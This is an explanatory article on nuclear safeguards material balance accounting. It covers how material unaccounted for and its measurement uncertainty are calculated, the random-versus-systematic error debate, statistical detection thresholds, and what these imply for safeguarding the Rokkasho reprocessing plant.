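# Material balance accounting and material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards

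## What a nuclear material balance is and what it is meant to detect

Nuclear material accounting means recording how much plutonium, uranium and thorium a site holds, and how much arrives and leaves. Governments require the companies and laboratories that handle these materials to keep such accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts in states that have a safeguards agreement with it. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and other technical means the agency uses to verify that material in peaceful use has not gone into weapons.

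Some sites can account for their nuclear material by counting sealed objects, but others handle it as liquid, powder or gas in pipes and vessels, and staff have to measure it. Because measurements have errors, the amount that the records imply at the end of an accounting period almost never exactly matches the amount that staff find. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), or the inventory difference by regulators in the United States. A MUF of two kilograms means that the two amounts differ by two kilograms, which does not show that this much material is missing. Someone then has to decide whether measurement error is enough to explain the difference.

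### Counting and measuring

At most nuclear reactors, fuel can be accounted for by counting assemblies, which are individually numbered bundles of metal-clad rods. The operator loads, moves and eventually stores each assembly without opening it. As the reactor runs, uranium burns up and plutonium forms inside the assemblies. The operator calculates both amounts from the energy the reactor has produced and records them as nuclear loss and nuclear production. These calculated figures may be somewhat wrong even if nobody has taken any material. Inspectors count the assemblies, read their identification numbers, examine seals and take radiation readings to check that every assembly is present, intact and genuine, since a state that wanted the plutonium might leave a dummy assembly in the rack. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes a site where all nuclear material stays in unopened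 units like these as an item facility, a category that also includes stores for reactor fuel.

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium, so the contents of many assemblies are mixed in the same tanks and no longer exist as separate units. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium hexafluoride gas. A fuel fabrication plant presses oxide powder into pellets and loads them into rods. All three are bulk-handling facilities. Pellets are treated as bulk material, although someone could in principle count them, because the plant does not identify them individually.

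Measuring the plutonium in a tank of solution takes several steps. Staff read the pressure or level in the tank and use an earlier calibration to convert the reading into a volume. They mix the solution, draw a small sample and send it to a laboratory, where chemists determine the concentration of plutonium and the proportions of its isotopes. Volume times concentration gives the mass, so 400 litres at 5 grams per litre contains 2 kilograms. For powder, staff weigh the can and analyse a sample of its contents. For scrap and other awkward material, they may instead measure the radiation or heat from the closed container. Any of these steps can introduce an error. For example, the calibration may have drifted, or the sample may differ slightly from the rest of the tank.

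### One balance, step by step

To set boundaries for the accounts, the operator divides the site into material balance areas, and the IAEA decides which areas to use for its own accounting. Staff must be able to determine the amount of material in every transfer into or out of an area and, when necessary, the whole stock inside it. A fuel fabrication plant may keep one area for powder and pellets and another for finished assemblies, which confines the difficulty of measuring to the first area. Each area has key measurement points, where the material is in a form that staff can measure, such as an input tank, a product store or a waste outlet.

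The period opens with a stock-taking, the physical inventory. From then on the operator records every addition and removal. When a delivery arrives, the receiving plant may measure it and get a different answer from the sender: if the sender declared 100 kg in a drum and the receiver finds 95 kg, the shipper-receiver difference is 5 kg. The balance report shows such differences on a separate line, apart from the MUF. The period closes with another physical inventory, usually a year after the first. Staff clear as much material as they can out of the equipment, list every container, and measure or estimate what each one holds. The balance is then

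MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

The expression in brackets is the book inventory, the amount of material that should be present. A hypothetical plant that turns plutonium oxide into reactor fuel might report the following figures for one year.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 120.0 |
| Additions: oxide received | 500.0 |
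| Removals: fuel shipped | 482.0 |
| Removals: measured waste | 3.0 |
| Book inventory at year's end | 135.0 |
| Ending physical inventory | 133.8 |
| MUF | +1.2 |

A positive MUF is an apparent loss, meaning that the staff found less material than the books showed. If they had found 135.7 kg, the MUF would have been −0.7 kg, an apparent gain. An apparent gain does not rule out a removal. It means that at least one figure in the account was wrong, and an error large enough to create 0.7 kg on paper could also have hidden the removal of a smaller amount.

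### Where the difference comes from

At an item facility, the MUF should be zero because the operator counts whole items, such as fuel assemblies. A nonzero MUF points to a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item, which the operator and the inspectors then have to trace. At a bulk-handling facility, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF, so a long run of exact zeros would look odd.

Much of the expected difference is measurement error, which can be random or systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next. If staff weigh the same can ten times, the readings scatter around an average, so highs and lows partly cancel when staff repeat a measurement or add up many. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, typically all those that share one calibration, and repetition does not remove it. A scale that reads 10 grams too high overstates the total mass of fifty cans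 by half a kilogram. Staff can check for such an error by weighing a standard of known mass and then correct the results, but the correction is itself uncertain and some unknown bias remains.

Holdup, the material that settles in pipes, filters, gloveboxes and other equipment, can also distort the balance. Some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. Operators are supposed to include holdup in the physical inventory, but they mostly estimate it with models of the equipment, which are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. If the estimate is too low, the plant shows an apparent loss while the material is still inside the building. When a later clean-out recovers the material, it appears as a gain.

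Unmeasured plutonium that leaves in waste, such as rags, discarded filters or liquid effluent, also raises the MUF. Clerical errors, such as entering a batch twice, misreading a label or swapping two digits, can raise or lower it. The IAEA's estimates of measurement uncertainty exclude such errors, so a single one can produce a MUF far larger than measurement uncertainty would explain.

In theft, someone takes material from the operator, whereas in diversion the state itself removes it from peaceful use. If the records of receipts, shipments and stocks are not falsified, material missing through either one appears in the MUF, along with differences that have innocent causes. The IAEA calls deliberate use of this "diversion into MUF". The diverter falsifies nothing and relies on measurement error being large enough to hide the removal. This error is expressed as σMUF, the standard deviation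 the MUF would have from measurement error alone. The chance of detection is low where measurements are poor, where a plant holds a lot of badly measured material, or where the plant is very large.

The size of the MUF therefore cannot identify its cause. In a booklet on safeguards at fuel-cycle plants, the IAEA (1985) said that anomalies generally have innocent causes, such as recording or measurement errors, but that inspectors must still follow up every one. That rule is reasonable, but at a plant that reports a non-zero MUF every year, someone must first decide which values warrant investigation.

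### How much, and how soon

The IAEA measures the amounts its inspectors try to detect in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in conversion and manufacture. It also depends on more than physics, since the IAEA acknowledged in 1985 that it had chosen its detection parameters by technical and political judgement and by consensus.

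The target for how quickly a diversion should be detected is based on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal weapon components. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set detection goals that roughly match those conversion times.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds, mixtures or scrap | One month |
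| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg uranium-235 | As for unirradiated plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235, or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals applied in states where the agency had not concluded that undeclared nuclear material and activities were absent. In other states, it could allow more time. One month is longer than the estimated conversion time for unirradiated plutonium in any form, so an inspectorate that exactly met its goal could still learn of a removal after the state had made the weapon components. A complete weapon could take longer than estimated, because the estimates omit transport and final assembly and assume that the state has already built its conversion plant and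 tested the process.

The two yardsticks correspond to two ways of taking material. In an abrupt diversion, the state removes a significant quantity at once. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the balance period. An annual balance is suited to detecting protracted diversion, but it comes too late to meet a one-month goal. Inspectors therefore also verify the inventory between stock-takings and use containment and surveillance. These measures include seals, cameras and sensors that show whether anyone has moved or touched the material.

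The goals are used to plan inspections and are not pass-or-fail standards. In 1985 the IAEA said that accounting could aim to detect a loss of one significant quantity or less at most bulk-handling facilities then under safeguards. At the others, it said, inspectors would still have some lower chance of detecting a loss of that size. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, for political as well as technical reasons. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts his argument.

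### What the 1972 model agreement asks for

The material balance is central to safeguards because of INFCIRC/153, the 1972 IAEA document that serves as the model for safeguards agreements under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, in force since 1970, obliges member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 defines the objective as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as complements.

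Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the agency's verification is a statement, for each material balance area, of the amount of material unaccounted for over a specific period, with limits of accuracy that reflect measurement uncertainty. The invented plant above had a MUF of 1.2 kg. If its σMUF were 0.8 kg, limits set two standard deviations either side would be −0.4 and +2.8 kg. Measurement error could then explain the whole difference, because zero lies inside that range, but a real loss of 2 kg would also fit the figures. If σMUF were 0.2 kg, the range would be 0.8 to 1.6 kg, and the MUF would need another explanation.

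Under the agreement, diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown" as well as removal for weapons, so the IAEA does not have to show where missing material went. Inspectors may look into the possible causes of a MUF during routine inspections. If the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, finds that the inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, paragraph 19 allows the Board to report the matter under the agency's statute, which can bring it before the United Nations Security Council. An unexplained difference can therefore have serious consequences for a state even if no one has proved a theft.

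### Who keeps the accounts and who checks them

The operator measures the material, keeps the records, takes the inventory and calculates the MUF and its uncertainty. The state runs a national system of accounting and control, through which it licenses and inspects operators and reports to the IAEA. The balance report is due within 30 days of the physical inventory. The IAEA then verifies what the state has reported. Under the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the state remains responsible for its own system up to verification. The operator, the state and the IAEA are all supposed to test the MUF against σMUF, and the IAEA must also judge whether legitimate measurement uncertainty explains the MUF well enough to rule out diversion.

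A national authority can treat the operator as a partner in guarding against theft by an employee or an intruder, but the IAEA has to allow for the possibility that the state is diverting material with the operator's help. In 1985 the IAEA compared this to airport security, which assumes that any bag might contain a forbidden object without suspecting a particular passenger. If the state is the diverter, both the plant's records and the state's reports come from the party under examination, so IAEA inspectors audit the paperwork and also take their own measurements on a sample of the declared material.

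A material balance, even a well-checked one, covers only material that has entered the accounts. A hidden plant running on undeclared uranium would not change the material unaccounted for (MUF) at any declared site. During the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA began to give more weight to whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct.

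## Why the uncertainty grows with the amount processed

If a plant processes twice as much plutonium with the same instruments, the uncertainty in its MUF roughly doubles. Random errors partly cancel over many batches, but the systematic error does not, and after a few dozen batches it makes up nearly all of σMUF. Operators can slow this growth, within limits, by recalibrating their instruments more often or by using the same method to measure what enters and what leaves.

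### The error model

Safeguards statisticians usually describe a measurement with this model:

measured value = true value × (1 + random error + systematic error)

Both errors are fractions of the true value. If a tank holds 40 kg of plutonium and the measurement has a random error of +0.4% and a systematic error of −0.1%, the staff record 40.12 kg. Nobody knows the two errors in any particular measurement, so statisticians can only estimate how widely each kind scatters. They express this as a standard deviation, δr for the random error and δs for the systematic error. They generally assume both errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so about two-thirds of errors fall within one standard deviation of zero.

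*MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) documents a program from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that simulates material balances. The program uses this model because it is common at the IAEA. It draws a new random error for every time step, but it draws the systematic error once for each location and applies it to every measurement there. In a real plant, the systematic error would also vary by chance, but it would change only with each calibration, not with each measurement.

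Pillay (1989) points out in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos training manual, that many measurement errors are proportional to the amount measured, so it makes sense to express them as percentages. Percentages also let us combine errors from different instruments. A scale has an error in grams and a laboratory method has one in concentration, but both can be expressed as a percentage of the plutonium in the batch.

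The model is an approximation. In the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the percentages for scales assume that the load is at least half of what the scale can weigh. According to the same document, volume measurements may contain an error of fixed size as well as a proportional one. A fixed error, such as that of a scale that always reads 10 grams too high, is added at every weighing, whatever the batch weighs, so weighing fewer, larger batches would reduce the total fixed error but not the proportional error.

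### Adding up the batches

Suppose that a plant receives n batches, each containing m kilograms, and measures them all under one calibration. Each batch has its own random error, r₁, r₂ and so on, but all of them have the same systematic error, s. The measured total is

n × m + m × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + n × m × s

The first term is the true total. The second contains the random errors, some positive and some negative. When the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Each batch contributes a variance of (m × δr)², so the sum over n batches has a variance of n × (m × δr)² and a standard deviation of m × δr × √n. Quadrupling the number of batches therefore only doubles the standard deviation of the random error.

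In the third term, the same s multiplies every batch. If it is positive, it makes every batch look too large. Its contribution to the standard deviation is n × m × δs, which is proportional to the total amount. Four times as many batches produce four times the systematic error. Putting the two parts together gives

variance of the measured total = n × (m × δr)² + (n × m × δs)²

For example, if each batch contains 40 kg of plutonium and is measured with a random error of 0.5% and a systematic error of 0.3%, the random error for one batch is 0.2 kg and the systematic error is 0.12 kg. The table gives standard deviations for different numbers of batches.

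| Batches | Total plutonium (kg) | Random part (kg) | Systematic part (kg) | Combined (kg) | Combined (% of total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 2.8 | 24 | 24 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 16,000 | 4.0 | 48 | 48 | 0.30 |

For a single batch, the random error is larger than the systematic error. By the third batch, the systematic error is larger, and at 200 batches it is more than eight times the random error. Halving the systematic error at that point would reduce the combined error from 24 kg to about 12 kg, while halving the random error would barely change it.

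The percentage uncertainty is nearly the same for 400 batches as for 200, so the larger plant measures its plutonium as well as the smaller one. But the uncertainty in kilograms doubles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The significant quantity of 8 kg is 0.1% of 8,000 kg and 0.05% of 16,000 kg. A fuel plant that received only 500 kg a year in similar batches, with the same instruments, would have an input uncertainty of about 1.7 kg.

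Some regulatory limits also rise with the amount processed. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires commercial fuel plants, which handle low-enriched uranium, to keep σMUF within 0.125% of the active inventory, according to *Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman, 2023), a technical note from the fuel manufacturer Westinghouse. The active inventory is all the material whose measurements during the period could have affected the MUF. A plant that doubled its active inventory could therefore double its uncertainty in kilograms and still comply.

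The formula for σMUF that Shoman derives can overstate the random error, because it multiplies both the random and systematic percentages by the total for the whole period, as if the plant had measured it once. For 200 batches, this would give a random error of 40 kg instead of 2.8 kg and a combined error of about 47 kg instead of 24 kg. An analyst can avoid this by following Shoman's advice to allow for repeated measurements, but must reduce only the random error, because repeating a measurement under one calibration leaves the systematic error unchanged.

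Coleman avoids the problem by working from individual batches. He squares the mass of each batch, adds the squares and multiplies the sum by the random variance. For analysts who have only the total, he allows a shortcut that replaces the sum of squares with the square of the total divided by the number of measurements. The shortcut is exact when all batches are the same size and too low otherwise. If 100 of the 200 batches held 20 kg each and the rest held 60 kg each, the random error would be 3.2 kg, but the shortcut would still give 2.8 kg. The difference hardly matters in this example because the systematic error is much larger.

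### From the input to the whole balance

The 24 kg covers only the plutonium entering the plant. The MUF also depends on what leaves and on the two physical inventories. Suppose the plant starts the year with 500 kg in its tanks, ships 7,960 kg of product in 199 batches, sends 20 kg to waste, and ends the year with 520 kg in its tanks. These figures balance exactly, so the true loss is zero.

If the plant measures the product with separate instruments that are as good as the input instruments, the product measurement adds another 24 kg of uncertainty. The two errors are independent, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two uncertainties, or about 34 kg.

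The two inventories add much less. Write C₀ for the opening inventory and C₁ for the closing one. If one calibration serves both stock-takings, the same systematic error s affects both. It contributes C₀ × s to the opening figure and C₁ × s to the closing figure, and because the balance subtracts one from the other, only (C₀ − C₁) × s remains. The variance of this difference is

C₀² × δs² + C₁² × δs² − 2 × C₀ × C₁ × δs²

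The last term is a covariance, which accounts for two errors that are correlated. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* includes it on the assumption that nobody recalibrates the instruments between the two inventories. A systematic error of 0.3% contributes an uncertainty of 0.06 kg to the difference between 500 and 520 kg if both inventories share a calibration, compared with 2.2 kg if the calibrations are independent. Sharing a calibration does not reduce the random errors, which come to about 1.1 kg for the two inventories together if the plant holds the material in ten equal tanks and measures each tank with a random error of 0.5%.

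The same reasoning applies to the whole balance. Coleman groups the material by measurement system, meaning a particular method applied to a particular type of material. For each system he calculates

random variance = δr² × (sum of the squared masses of all batches measured)

systematic variance = δs² × (opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory)²

The second line includes only the amounts that the system measured. The square of σMUF is the sum of both variances over all the systems. The systematic error of a system that measures only the input applies to the full 8,000 kg, whereas that of a system that measures both inventories applies only to the 20 kg difference between them.

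Some material does not contribute to σMUF. If a sealed fuel rod is in the opening inventory and the plant later ships it at the same recorded value, any error in that value appears on both sides of the balance and cancels. Coleman removes such items before calculating σMUF. In a test where he left them in, he overestimated the active inventory by about 150% and σMUF by nearly as much. An analyst who made this mistake would accept MUF values too large for the real measurement errors to explain.

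### Recalibrating more often

The systematic error on the input is 24 kg if the staff use one calibration for the whole year. Suppose instead that they recalibrate every month and each calibration has an independent error. Each month's 667 kg then has a systematic error of 2 kg. The twelve monthly errors partly cancel, so their total is 2 × √12, or about 7 kg. With the random error included, the input uncertainty falls from 24 kg to 7.5 kg.

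Recalibration in effect turns systematic error into random error. If the staff recalibrated independently before every batch, no two batches would share a calibration error, and the systematic part of the uncertainty would shrink to 1.7 kg. Shoman describes systematic errors as short-term biases and says they behave like random errors over a long enough time.

The uncertainty still grows with the amount processed. If the plant doubles its input and keeps to twelve calibrations a year, the systematic part doubles from 7 to 14 kg. If it instead recalibrates after a fixed number of batches, the number of calibrations also doubles, and the systematic part grows by a factor of √2, to about 10 kg. To hold it at 7 kg, the plant would need four times as many calibrations, or 48 a year.

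Successive calibrations are also rarely independent. Coleman lists three usual sources of a system's systematic error. The first is scatter in the staff's measurements of reference standards, which has less effect as they take more measurements. The second is the limited resolution of the instrument's display. The third is uncertainty in the calibration itself, or in the standard's certified value if the staff use only one standard. If the certificate overstates the plutonium in a standard by 0.2%, every calibration against that standard repeats the error.

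This makes a large difference in the example. Suppose the 0.3% systematic error consists of 0.2% from the standard and about 0.22% from sources that change at each calibration (the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares). Over 8,000 kg, the standard contributes 16 kg however often the staff recalibrate. Twelve calibrations reduce the rest from 18 to 5 kg. The input uncertainty, including random error, is then 17 kg instead of 7.5 kg. To get below 16 kg, the plant would need better standards, or several standards whose errors are independent.

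Recalibration also does not remove errors that arise outside the instrument. If a tank is poorly mixed and the sampling tube always draws from the same layer, a newly calibrated laboratory instrument will give an accurate result for an unrepresentative sample. Another obstacle is that some equipment takes a lot of work to recalibrate. Staff can check a scale with a set of weights in minutes, but to recalibrate a process tank they have to empty it and refill it with known amounts of liquid.

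Recalibration can increase the uncertainty in one part of the balance. If the staff recalibrate the tanks between the two stock-takings, the inventory errors no longer cancel, and the systematic uncertainty in the inventory difference rises from 0.06 to 2.2 kg. This increase is small compared with the benefit of recalibrating at a plant with 8,000 kg of input and only 500 kg in its tanks, but it could outweigh the benefit at a plant with a large inventory and little throughput.

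### When a shared bias cancels

A bias mostly cancels out of the balance if it affects the input and the output equally. Suppose a plant measures both with the same system, which reads 0.3% too high. An input of 8,000 kg looks 24 kg larger than it is, and so does the output, so the balance barely changes. If someone removes 8 kg, the books still show the loss, but as 8.024 kg, which is 0.3% too high.

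In the example, if one system measured both input and product, its systematic error would apply only to the difference between 8,000 and 7,960 kg and would come to 0.12 kg. The uncertainty from the two flows would then be about 4 kg, almost all of it random, compared with 34 kg when the instruments are separate. Monthly recalibration could not reduce the uncertainty as much.

At most processing plants, systematic errors on receipts and shipments cannot cancel this way, because the plants change the form of the material. Coleman's example is a uranium fuel plant, which receives uranium hexafluoride and ships uranium dioxide inside fuel rods. The plant weighs and samples the two materials in different ways, so the systematic error on the receipts has no matching error on the shipments. At a reprocessing plant, the input is a highly radioactive solution of dissolved fuel in a tank, while the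 product may be a purified powder that staff can weigh in cans, so an error in the tank's volume calibration has no counterpart in the weighing.

The input and product measurements may still share part of their error, because one laboratory may analyse both materials against the same standard. Suppose the 0.3% systematic error consists of 0.2% from the laboratory and 0.22% from the tank or scale. If the laboratory's error is the same for both materials, it cancels, and the uncertainty of the two flows falls from 34 to about 26 kg.

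Whether the laboratory's error is the same for different materials has to be shown for each plant, because impurities in dissolved fuel may disturb an analysis that works well on pure product. Coleman treats one titrator, an instrument for chemical analysis, as a separate measurement system for each type of material it measures, and so assumes no cancellation of errors between materials. This is the cautious choice, because an analyst who wrongly assumed cancellation would make σMUF too small and mistake ordinary measurement error for a sign of missing material.

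If the staff recalibrate after plutonium enters the plant and before it leaves, its input and output measurements no longer share the part of the error that changed, so that part does not cancel. Frequent recalibration therefore reduces cancellation unless material passes through the plant quickly or the main shared error comes from the calibration standard, which recalibration does not remove.

### Waste and holdup

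Neither remedy does much to reduce errors in measuring waste. Drums of rags, filters and scrap contain plutonium in uneven amounts and in forms that are hard to sample, and staff measure them with different methods from those they use for the main flows. An error in the waste measurements therefore has no matching error elsewhere in the balance to cancel it, and recalibrating the input tank does not affect it.

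Suppose the staff measure the 20 kg of plutonium in waste with a shared error of 20%, or 4 kg. This adds almost nothing to σMUF when the main flows have an uncertainty of 34 kg. But if a single measurement system reduced the uncertainty of the flows and inventories to about 4 kg, the waste would raise σMUF to nearly 6 kg. After a plant improves its main measurements, a stream containing 0.25% of its plutonium may therefore account for about half of the remaining variance.

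Coleman recommends ranking measurement systems by their share of the total variance, and finds that a few systems usually account for 90% of it. If a method for measuring holdup accounts for a far larger share of the variance than of the material, it should be among the first to be improved.

The error model does not account for holdup that staff cannot measure, because a percentage error on a recorded value of zero is still zero. If this holdup grows by 5 kg over the year, the MUF rises by 5 kg. More accurate input and product measurements would show the 5 kg more clearly but would not locate the material. A constant amount of unmeasured holdup does not change the MUF, because leaving it out of both inventories does not affect the difference between them. Changes in holdup may be larger at a plant that processes more material or cleans its equipment irregularly.

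Pillay describes a way to include such changes in the calculation. The operator cleans the equipment at regular intervals, in the same way each time, measures what remains, and uses the results to model how material accumulates. The model's uncertainty then becomes part of the uncertainty of the balance. The manual also describes estimating the material inside a process by subtracting what has come out from what has gone in. Such an estimate may be useful for running the plant, but it cannot be used to test the balance, because it is calculated from the transfers and so always agrees with them.

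Coleman's calculation covers only measurement uncertainty, so that any other cause of a difference is more likely to stand out. The drawback is that a change in holdup can stand out in the same way as a theft.

### The dispute over systematic error

The division into random and systematic error has been controversial. Many laboratories follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), an international standard for stating the uncertainty of a measurement result. A chemist who follows it writes down how the result depends on each input, such as the sample's weight, the instrument's reading and the value of the reference standard, then estimates the uncertainty of each input and combines these into a single uncertainty for the result. The guide, published as ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), has an annex with a section headed "Justification for treating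 all uncertainty components identically".

Safeguards specialists developed the IAEA's approach to measurement uncertainty in the 1970s and 1980s to judge whether accounting differences such as the MUF were statistically significant, according to the conference abstract *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation* (2014). They needed to know the uncertainty of a sum of many results, which depends on how much of the error those results share.

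The two groups disagreed in 2010, when the IAEA convened experts to revise its target values, the uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve. The IAEA describes the discussion as "passionate". Some participants, citing the GUM, asked why the tables gave separate random and systematic figures instead of one total. Safeguards evaluators replied that they needed the separate figures to calculate the uncertainty of a material balance. The experts kept both figures and added a column for the total.

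The example shows why the evaluators insisted on separate figures for random and systematic errors. A random error of 0.5% and a systematic error of 0.3% combine to 0.58% for one batch. If a laboratory reported only the 0.58%, an analyst adding up 200 batches would have to guess how much of that error was common to all of them. The correct input uncertainty is 24 kg, but the analyst would get 3.3 kg by treating all the error as random and 47 kg by treating it all as systematic.

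A single total for each result is still enough if the laboratory also reports how strongly the results are correlated. In the example, the shared error accounts for about 26% of the variance of each result, so any two results have a correlation of 0.26. Adding the covariances of all the pairs to the 200 individual variances again gives 24 kg. The GUM and the IAEA model therefore give the same answer when the analyst has the same information. Alique, Aregbe and colleagues (2022) set out to reconcile the two approaches in *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards*, and the IAEA reports that their paper shows the two are mathematically equivalent.

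Much of the disagreement was therefore about terminology. Whether an error is called random or systematic depends on which measurements share it and the period over which someone adds them up. A chemist certifying one result treats the remaining calibration error as one of several sources of uncertainty. An evaluator adding up a year's results treats it as systematic for as long as the calibration lasts, but can treat it as random over several years and many calibrations, because it may then average out.

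Under the GUM, a laboratory calculates an uncertainty from its known sources, so it will report too small a figure if it overlooks one. The IAEA instead derives its initial estimates from more than 30 years of paired results, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material. The differences between their results include the effects of errors that nobody has identified, and the IAEA suggests comparing the two kinds of estimate to find sources that the laboratories have missed. But if the operator and the inspector both rely on the same faulty standard, their results can both be wrong and still agree closely, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

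## How small a loss one balance can detect

Inspectors investigate a MUF value if it exceeds a threshold, which they set in advance as a multiple of σMUF. With the usual threshold, a plant has to lose about 3.3 times σMUF in one balance period for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss. At a small fuel plant, that loss may be two or three kilograms of plutonium. At the largest reprocessing plants, if σMUF is 1% of the plutonium they process, the loss would have to be more than 200 kg a year, or over 25 significant quantities.

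### The test

Statisticians treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses. If nothing is missing, the MUF is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σMUF. If someone has removed L kilograms, the measurement errors stay much the same, but the books show L kilograms more than the plant holds, so the distribution shifts to centre on L. Unless L is several times σMUF, the two distributions overlap, and a MUF in the overlap could have come from either.

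The inspectors can therefore raise a false alarm if the MUF exceeds the threshold when no material is missing, or miss a loss if the MUF stays below the threshold when some is missing. The false alarm probability is the chance that the MUF exceeds the threshold when nothing is missing. The detection probability is the chance that it exceeds the threshold when material is missing, and it depends on how much is missing.

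Suppose the inspectors accept a false alarm probability of 5%. In a normal distribution, 5% of the values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the threshold is 1.645 × σMUF. For a loss of L to push the MUF over this threshold 95% of the time, the centre of the shifted distribution has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above it. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is

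L = (1.645 + 1.645) × σMUF = 3.29 × σMUF, or about 3.3 × σMUF

The hypothetical fuel plant in the first section reported a MUF of 1.2 kg. With a σMUF of 0.8 kg, the alarm threshold is 1.3 kg, so this MUF triggers no alarm. A loss would have to be at least 2.6 kg to have a 95% chance of triggering one. With a σMUF of 0.2 kg, the threshold falls to 0.33 kg, and the same MUF is well above it.

The chance of detecting any other loss is the share of a normal distribution that lies below (L/σMUF − 1.645) standard deviations.

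| Loss, as a multiple of σMUF | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 1.645 (the threshold) | 50% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 3.29 | 95% |
| 4 | 99% |

A loss equal to the threshold has an even chance of detection, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. The loss that inspectors can expect to detect is therefore larger, about twice the threshold, and the two are easy to confuse.

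The percentages hold only if the inspectors know σMUF and only measurement error and theft affect the balance. Suppose σMUF is 32 kg. If the inspectors believe it is 16 kg, they will set the threshold too low and get false alarms in 21% of balances. If they believe it is 64 kg, they will set it too high and detect a loss of 105 kg only half the time instead of 95% of the time. An unmeasured increase in holdup can also cause false alarms. At a plant with a σMUF of 6 kg, an increase of 5 kg raises their probability from 5% to 21%.

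For years the IAEA often lacked good values of σMUF. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that the data on measurement errors were often incomplete or too poor to support a conclusion. Inspectors therefore had few firm grounds for challenging an operator's figures. By 1995, the IAEA had begun to estimate operators' errors from its own measurements of the same samples.

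### Rokkasho

Japan has been building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, since the 1990s. In 1995 OTA expected it to be fully operating by about 2005, and noted that no plant of that size was then under full IAEA safeguards. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, published its latest provisional schedule on 28 January 2026. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant is to reprocess 70 tonnes of spent fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027 and extract 0.6 tonnes of plutonium. By fiscal 2030 it is to reprocess 400 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. It is designed to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year, which would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium if the fuel is 1% plutonium.

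The test requires a value for σMUF. The IAEA's general figure for closing the balance at a reprocessing plant is 1% of throughput, the amount processed between physical inventories. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that this figure was the same in 2001 as in 1990. The table applies the 1% figure to a single balance covering each period.

| Period | Plutonium processed (t) | σMUF (kg) | Alarm threshold (kg) | Loss with 95% chance of detection (kg) | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
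|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of fiscal 2027 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 38% |
| Fiscal 2030 | 3.2 | 32 | 53 | 105 | 8% |
| Full design capacity | 8 | 80 | 132 | 263 | 6% |

Even in the first half-year, the loss of a significant quantity would probably not trigger an alarm. At full capacity, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is 6%, hardly more than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. If someone removed 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, there would be no alarm about three times in four.

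To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, σMUF must be at most 8/3.29, or 2.4 kg. This limit is 0.4% of throughput in the first half-year, 0.08% in fiscal 2030 and 0.03% at full capacity. At full capacity, the measurements would have to be about 33 times as accurate as the 1% figure implies.

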